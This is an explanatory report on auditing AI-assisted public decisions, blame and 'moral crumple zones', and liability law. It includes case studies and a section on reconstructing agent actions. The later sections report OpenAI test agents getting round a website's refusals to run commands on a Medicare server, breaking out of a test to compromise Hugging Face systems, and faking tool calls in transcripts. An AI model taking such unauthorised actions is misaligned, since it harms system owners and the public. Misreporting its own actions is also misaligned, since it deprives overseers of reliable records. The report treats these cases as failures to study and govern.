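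Comparing the caseworker's decision with the AI's doesn't show whether either was right, so the team has to find the right answer for all 300 claims by asking for payslips or ringing claimants. At an hour per claim, that would occupy two or three caseworkers for a month.

The team should expect 6 errors if the AI is right on 98% of these claims and 21 if it is right on 93%. Chance will move the actual count up or down, so the team needs to choose a cut-off before it starts. With a cut-off of 12 errors, the risks are small:

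| True accuracy | Expected errors in 300 | Chance of finding 12 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 6 | 2% |
| 93% | 21 | 99% |

With only 50 claims, the expected counts would be 1 and 3.5, which are too close for a reliable answer.

Suppose the team finds 15 errors. The estimated error rate is then 5%, with a confidence interval of roughly 3% to 8%. That implies between 210 and 560 wrong decisions a month among the 7,000, compared with the 140 the office had accepted. The head of service should stop relying on the 98% figure and send some of these claims to caseworkers until the provider corrects the system.

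The 15 errors are also worth reading one by one. If 11 involve jobs that ended recently, the office has found a cause and can add a trigger or a question to the claim form. But the sample can't show that the AI treats carers fairly. If carers make 2% of these claims, a random sample of 300 will include about six from carers, so the team would need a separate, larger sample of carers.

### Auditors inside and outside the organisation

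An internal team could run this audit every few months. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, sets out a procedure for internal audits that accompany a system's development. The auditors set the scope, map the people involved, collect documents, test the system and reflect on the results. They can see material that outsiders rarely get and raise a problem before the system harms anyone.

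Internal auditors' weakness is that they work for the organisation they audit. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual corporate remedy, the "three lines of defence". The people doing the work manage its risks, a separate compliance function advises and checks them, and internal audit reports directly to the board. Caetano and colleagues add that auditors are used to asking staff why they made a decision, which is harder with an automated system, particularly if it keeps no record of its reasons.

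An external auditor is more independent but may get less access. The provider often holds the training data and the model's inner workings, so even the deployer can't show them to her. She also depends on fees, usually from the organisation she is auditing.

The office could use the two kinds of audit together. The internal team would do the regular sampling, and an external auditor would reinvestigate perhaps 50 of the team's 300 claims, along with some she picked from the log herself. If she found wrong decisions that the internal team had marked correct, the council would know not to trust the larger audit.

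### What happened in New York

New York City has required external audits of some hiring software since July 2023, under Local Law 144. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), employers must commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary on their website and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio is 30 / 40, or 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

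For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports for 18 employers and notices for 13. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because some may not have used such software and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. The researchers use "null compliance" to mean that outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

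The main reason is that the law's scope depends on how much weight people give the tool. It covers employers that rely on the tool's score alone, weigh it more heavily than any other factor or use it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so an employer can escape the audit by asserting that its recruiters use their own judgement, without having to show that they do.

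Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Most of the tools may be fair, or employers may have withheld the worse results. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law requires nothing of an employer whose audit finds a disparity.

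Enforcement was weak too. *Local Law 144 statistics*, from aiauditsusa.pages.dev, reports that a 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller found at least 17 potential violations among 32 companies where the city had flagged one problem. The city has since promised to enforce the law more actively.

Even full compliance might reveal little about human review. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules don't specify whether the audit covers the software alone or the whole decision process, or how the auditor gets access. An audit of the software alone could show that it favours men, but not whether recruiters correct this bias or make it worse. To test human oversight, a law would need to require a comparison of the software's recommendations with the final decisions, and proof from any organisation that claims an exemption because people make the decisions.

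### Reconstructing what an agent did

An agent's work is harder to reconstruct than a single refusal. Suppose one agent divides the work on the carer's claim among several others, and the carer is paid the wrong amount. The model's provider holds some of the evidence, and the rest is in the office's email, payment and records systems. The clocks on these systems may show different times, and one supplier may already have deleted its logs.

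*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) identifies three problems with such systems: the decision emerges from many steps, the evidence is scattered among them, and it is unclear who was responsible for what. Solozobov rated how many of six groups of audit evidence different systems produce without extra logging. Fixed-rule systems produced five, a conventional machine-learning model with a human reviewer produced one, and systems in which several agents delegate to each other did not fully produce any. These are his own ratings, not measurements, and he excludes simple agents with a fixed set of actions.

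Kainan and Hershman propose logging each agent session, including its prompts, tool calls and results, then linking every session that affected an outcome in one signed record. The record must name an accountable owner, but naming a human reviewer is optional. A separate system can then block the release of work if the record is missing. Kainan and Hershman, who both work for the software company JFrog, describe the design but do not report how it performs in use.

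They also want the logs kept out of the agent's reach. Their paper cites a review of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and compromised systems at Hugging Face. The review found faked tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so an auditor should not accept an agent's transcript as proof of what the agent did.

The benefits office could give each claim a number and require every tool to write that number, with the time, in its own log. If the agent's transcript contains "payslip received", the auditor can look for the payslip in the email system. The office needs to put this requirement and a common retention period in its contracts, because suppliers can't produce logs that no longer exist.

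### What records cannot prove

A record shows the information the AI received, but that information may be wrong. In the carer's case, even a flawless log would contain the incorrect income of £1,400. The log also wouldn't reveal wrong refusals that nobody appealed, so an auditor still needs to investigate a random sample of cases.

A log can't prove that a reviewer paid attention. Solozobov concedes that his records can't separate a substantive override from a ceremonial one. It is easier to show that a review was bad than that it was good. A caseworker who approves a 12-page file in three seconds didn't read it, but one who has it open for 19 minutes may have been doing something else. Planted errors can show that a team usually catches mistakes, but not that anyone was concentrating on a particular claim.

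The reasons in the log have a similar weakness. A caseworker may write "income discrepancy" just because the form requires a reason. A language model's stated reason is another output, and it may not describe what produced the decision. The office can test the explanation by changing the tax record to £900 and running the claim again, several times if the model's answers vary. If the model still refuses the carer, the income gap can't be the whole explanation. If it now approves her, the gap mattered, but something missing from its explanation may have mattered too.

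## Who is held responsible when shared decisions fail?

A complete record can show what a caseworker saw before he signed the carer's refusal, but not who should be held responsible for it. He made the last decision, the head of service set his workload, and the provider supplied the update that made refusals more common. Madeleine Clare Elish thinks the blame often goes to someone in the caseworker's position. Her *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how a person can be wrongly held responsible for an automated system that he or she had little control over.

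The term "moral crumple zone" comes from cars, in which a crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers. It can arise by accident or by intention.

A case fits Elish's description only if the person nearest the failure takes most of the blame despite having had little power to prevent it. Whether this usually happens is a factual question.

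### The test driver in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was wheeling a bicycle across the road at night. The car was driving itself, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the system made a mistake.

KQED reported that the system detected Herzberg about six seconds before the car hit her but didn't slow down. The car's built-in emergency braking was switched off. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* explains that the software couldn't tell whether she was a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside marked crossings. It identified a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to brake safely. The system was also "not designed to alert the operator", according to a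 preliminary report quoted by Connecticut Public (2018).

Vasquez therefore had a few seconds and no useful warning, but she could brake and steer. She told investigators that she had been monitoring the system's interface, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that her phone had distracted her. It named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

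The NTSB also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and a failure to guard against complacency. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and managers rarely checked the video from inside the cars. Prosecutors nevertheless found no basis for charging the company. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

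Elish's description fits only part of this case. Vasquez had real control over the car, so it was reasonable to hold her partly responsible. But she alone faced criminal charges, even though Uber had given one person a monotonous job that people do badly and had seldom checked how she did it.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple arithmetic, not machine learning. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income they had declared while claiming benefits.

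Suppose a man earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the second half. He correctly declared no income for those 13 fortnights. The scheme would assume he had earned A$1,000 in each of them, which would make it look as if he had hidden A$13,000.

Before Robodebt, staff investigated such discrepancies, often by asking employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were several years old. They were best placed to check the calculation, but they had no authority over it and often lacked the evidence.

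The royal commission into the scheme reported in 2023 that several warnings had reached people with the power to stop it. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. Front-line staff objected. Tribunal members later ruled against individual debts, but the department neither appealed nor changed its method, so the rulings affected only the people who had brought the cases.

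The government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. Taxpayers funded the refunds and compensation, including a further A$475 million agreed in 2025. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, two of them former heads of department, had breached the code of conduct a total of 97 times. It could not impose workplace penalties on those who had already left.

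Recipients suffered most of the harm from Robodebt. The inquiry blamed senior officials and ministers, although this took years. Front-line staff did not become a "moral crumple zone", the term for people who are blamed when a system they had little control over fails.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax office wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a machine-learning model, introduced in 2013, that was used in part of the process. It scored applications for their risk of error or fraud, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but the system didn't show them why a score was high.

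The model influenced whom the office investigated, but a separate rule that didn't depend on AI caused much of the financial damage. If parents couldn't prove that they had paid their own share of the childcare costs, the office could reclaim a whole year's benefit, even if the missing amount was small. Officials believed that the law gave them no discretion, and the country's highest administrative court supported this reading until 2019. Some parents would therefore have faced the same harsh procedure even if the model had been more accurate.

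In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, warned that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and advised it to compensate them. Her managers did not follow the advice. A parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next government. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax office.

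### Denials by American health insurers

ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The software, called PxDx, used a fixed rule rather than machine learning to check whether a patient's diagnosis was on Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses for the test or treatment. A doctor then signed the denials in batches. Cigna replied that the tool speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures and doesn't deny anyone care, because patients have already had the treatment.

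UnitedHealth used a prediction tool, nH Predict, to estimate how long older patients would need care after leaving hospital. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a class action filed in 2023, families allege that the company used these estimates to override doctors and end payment too early. They also allege that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the 90% doesn't measure the tool's overall error rate. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

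In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota let the families pursue claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, and dismissed their other claims. The company had promised in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the contract claim depends partly on whether they did. The following month, a judge in California let parts of a class action against Cigna proceed. Neither judge ruled on whether the allegations were true.

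The doctors at Cigna had formal authority and medical training, but they could not use either in the average of 1.2 seconds they spent on each case. The lawsuits target the insurers, not the doctors who signed the denials. Patients were the first to suffer, and because so few appealed, most denials never reached anyone who might have reversed them.

### Ninety-seven days in Australia

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI was testing the agent internally and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

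When the website refused some of the agent's requests, the agent found a way round the refusals. According to OpenAI's later email to the agency that runs the site, the agent ran instructions on the server without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records.

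As far as the published accounts show, no one had to approve these actions before they took effect. OpenAI's security team found the incident only when it reviewed old test runs. The table, which uses Australian dates, shows how slowly the news spread.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the agent got in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Agent opens the files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
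| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the site | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency's cybersecurity staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the site | 88 |
| 19 September | Prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI took 54 days to notice the breach, which was a failure of monitoring. It found this breach while reviewing billions of test and training runs after its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and might not have found it otherwise. The government hadn't noticed either. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the company's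 email.

The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew about the incident and the site might still have been vulnerable. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports the company's explanation that it had been "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI then wrote to an inbox for security tips from the public, where the email sat for almost 36 hours. Kwon told the hearing that staff had regarded the incident as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

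The government was responsible for the final delay. Services Australia's technical staff had begun work on the problem, but the prime minister's office did not hear about it until nine days after OpenAI's email.

Kwon said OpenAI now notifies affected organisations even when it doesn't fully understand what has happened. It also monitors models in real time during tests, which he said let it warn the New South Wales government of another breach within 48 hours. Both changes address the delays in this case, though one quick warning is little evidence that they work reliably.

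OpenAI has apologised but will face no criminal penalty over the Medicare breach, according to a Guardian report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Albanese called the privacy impact minor. There was no operator to blame, so nobody became a moral crumple zone.

### Telling other people in time

EU data protection law offers a better model for early notice. An organisation must report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It can supply the details later, in phases. Article 73 of the AI Act generally gives providers 15 days to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, and less time for the most serious ones. It also permits an incomplete first report. It is unclear whether either rule would have covered the Medicare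 breach, even in Europe, because the breach apparently exposed no personal data and the agent was only being tested.

Australia may introduce a broader duty. On 10 November 2026, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* says companies will have to report immediately when their models go rogue, but the recommendation only asks the government to "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no duty and sets no start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

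Without waiting for a law, the benefits office could require its provider to report any suspected fault within 48 hours to both the technical team and the head of service, and to phone if neither has replied by the next working day. The first message could briefly state which versions are affected, what the provider knows and doesn't know, and what the office should stop doing in the meantime. Some warnings will be false alarms, but 29 days of silence about the March update would mean hundreds of wrongful refusals.

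### Where the blame went

| Case | Kind of system | What people were meant to check | Time, information and authority | Where escalation stopped | Who bore the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber in Tempe | Machine learning with fixed driving rules | Driver watched the road and the system | About six seconds, no useful warning, full control of the brakes | Software didn't alert the driver in time | Herzberg died; driver convicted; company not charged |
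| Robodebt | Fixed arithmetic | Recipients had to disprove debts | Old payslips, no authority over the method | Senior officials, despite warnings from lawyers, staff and tribunals | Recipients, then taxpayers; findings against 12 officials |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Machine-learning risk score and fixed recovery rules | Officials reviewed high-risk applications | No reasons for the score; officials believed they had no discretion | Managers, who didn't follow a lawyer's advice | Parents; cabinet resigned |
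| US health insurers | Fixed matching rule (Cigna); prediction tool (UnitedHealth) | Doctors or clinical staff judged claims | Reported 1.2 seconds per claim at Cigna, with formal authority | Few patients appealed | Patients; insurers face lawsuits |
| Medicare portal | AI agent built on a language model | OpenAI's staff reviewed test runs afterwards | Billions of runs, no effective live alarm | OpenAI for 29 days, then a public inbox | Government had to investigate and repair; OpenAI apologised |

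Only the Uber case comes close to a moral crumple zone, and even there the driver was partly at fault. In the other four, the main problem was that the people with the most power over the system faced consequences late or not at all, while the people it affected suffered first.

These are famous cases, though, and journalists, judges or official inquiries examined all of them. If a benefits office quietly disciplines a caseworker for missing one of the AI's errors, nobody will hold an inquiry. Moral crumple zones may therefore be more common than the table suggests.

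In Robodebt and the Dutch scandal, people close to the work noticed the problem and reported it, but their superiors had the power to ignore them, so more attentive reviewers wouldn't have helped much. This supports Green's demand that agencies justify their systems before using them.

### Reviewer, deployer and provider in law

The AI Act places duties on providers and deployers, not on the individual reviewer. Breaching them can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, although each member state decides how far it will fine its public authorities. A carer can't claim any of that money, so she needs a separate route to compensation.

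The person harmed would rarely sue the caseworker, because in most legal systems an employer is liable for harm its staff cause through carelessness at work. The reviewer can still face discipline, and a doctor can lose her licence. Criminal charges are possible in extreme cases, as Vasquez's conviction shows.

The deployer is the carer's most obvious target. She can appeal against the refusal under the benefits rules, and claim compensation under the GDPR if the office harmed her by breaking data protection law. Otherwise she depends on national law, which may require her to prove that the office was at fault and that this fault caused her loss. This is difficult if the evidence is inside a system she can't examine.

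A new EU Product Liability Directive makes claims against providers easier. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the provider was careless. A court can order the provider to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if the provider refuses. In very complex cases, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely.

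Suppose screening software misses a tumour because of a defect, and the radiologist misses it too. The provider can't reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that the radiologist should have caught the error. This rule is a useful protection against moral crumple zones, because the provider can't escape liability for a defect by adding a reviewer. The provider can still try to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. It might also argue that the software was safe when used as instructed, with a radiologist checking every scan. A court would then have to decide how much checking the provider could reasonably expect.

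A deployer, such as a hospital, can also become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original provider's control, but not merely by using the software as supplied.

The directive would do little for the carer. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination by itself. If the refusal cost her only her housing money, she would have no claim against the provider under the directive.

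The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Member states' own fault rules therefore still apply.

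The withdrawn proposal also had a gap, because its introductory text excluded cases in which the AI only gave advice and a person made the harmful decision, on the ground that the damage could be traced to that person. It would not cover the carer's refusal if a caseworker had signed it after seeing "refuse, 70%". That reasoning works well if the caseworker made a genuine decision, but it is weak if he had forty files to clear that morning and little time to consider each one.

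The United States has also not settled who is liable when a medical AI tool makes a wrong prediction or recommendation, according to a December 2024 House of Representatives task force report described in Mondaq's *Bipartisan House Task Force Releases Report On AI*.

### Does anyone take care if nobody takes the blame?

A common reply to Elish is that people are more careful when they expect to answer for their mistakes. If only the organisation is responsible, a caseworker can click through his files knowing that somebody else will face the consequences. Senior staff can be just as careless, because shareholders pay a large company's fines and taxpayers paid the compensation for Robodebt. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, quoted by Bot Mutiny, argues that AI companies are too rich for fines to work and that the people in charge should be criminally liable.

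Senior people can change the system, which is a strong argument for holding them responsible. British banking regulation provides a model. Banks must record which senior manager is responsible for each area, and regulators can penalise that manager personally if the bank breaks the rules there and she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Australia's review suggests a similar test for companies, through a possible offence of failing to take reasonable steps to stop an AI model from doing harm. The offence would need careful drafting, or companies might respond with paperwork designed to look reasonable in court.

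The argument is weaker for reviewers. Suppose a caseworker reviews 360 claims a month, the AI is wrong on 36 of them, and he catches 40% of the errors, the same as his colleagues. He will miss about 22 errors a month. If a claimant loses her home because of one of them and a newspaper reports it, punishing him would mean punishing bad luck. It would also give his colleagues a reason to hide their own mistakes, which the quality team needs to know about.

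The safety researcher James Reason popularised a better test, which is whether a similarly qualified colleague would probably have done the same in the same situation. If so, blaming the individual is unlikely to prevent a repeat. The office can apply this test using data from its planted errors. If 60% of caseworkers miss the same error, the problem is with the job. But it is fair to discipline a caseworker who had plenty of time to read a file and approved it unopened. By the same reasoning, it was fair to hold Vasquez's inattention against her, but she shouldn't have had to answer for Uber's decision to remove the second crew member.

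Besides the time, information and power that Crootof and colleagues consider necessary for fair responsibility, a caseworker needs protection when he uses that power. His contract should provide it:

- He can return a claim undecided if he runs out of time, and the office can't count this against him.
- If he reports a pattern of errors in writing, whoever receives the report becomes responsible for deciding what to do about later cases.
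- The office pays his legal costs and any compensation unless he acted deliberately or recklessly.
- He can report his own mistakes without punishment, under the same exception.
- Someone outside his chain of command investigates serious failures, and he can see the decision record and respond before they reach a conclusion.

European aviation law generally protects staff who report safety incidents, except in cases of wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk. The Australian review also recommends considering protection for AI developers who promptly report incidents and near misses. Such protection should cover the act of reporting but not the underlying harm, or a company could escape the consequences of a reckless test by reporting it promptly.

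These protections might make reviewers careless. Nobody knows how large that effect would be, because the experiments by Dratsch, Qazi and Xu did not vary the penalty for missing an error. The office could measure it by comparing the share of planted errors that reviewers catch before and after the protections are introduced. If that share fell, the office could improve supervision or tighten the rules on unopened files before it considered penalising caseworkers for honest mistakes.
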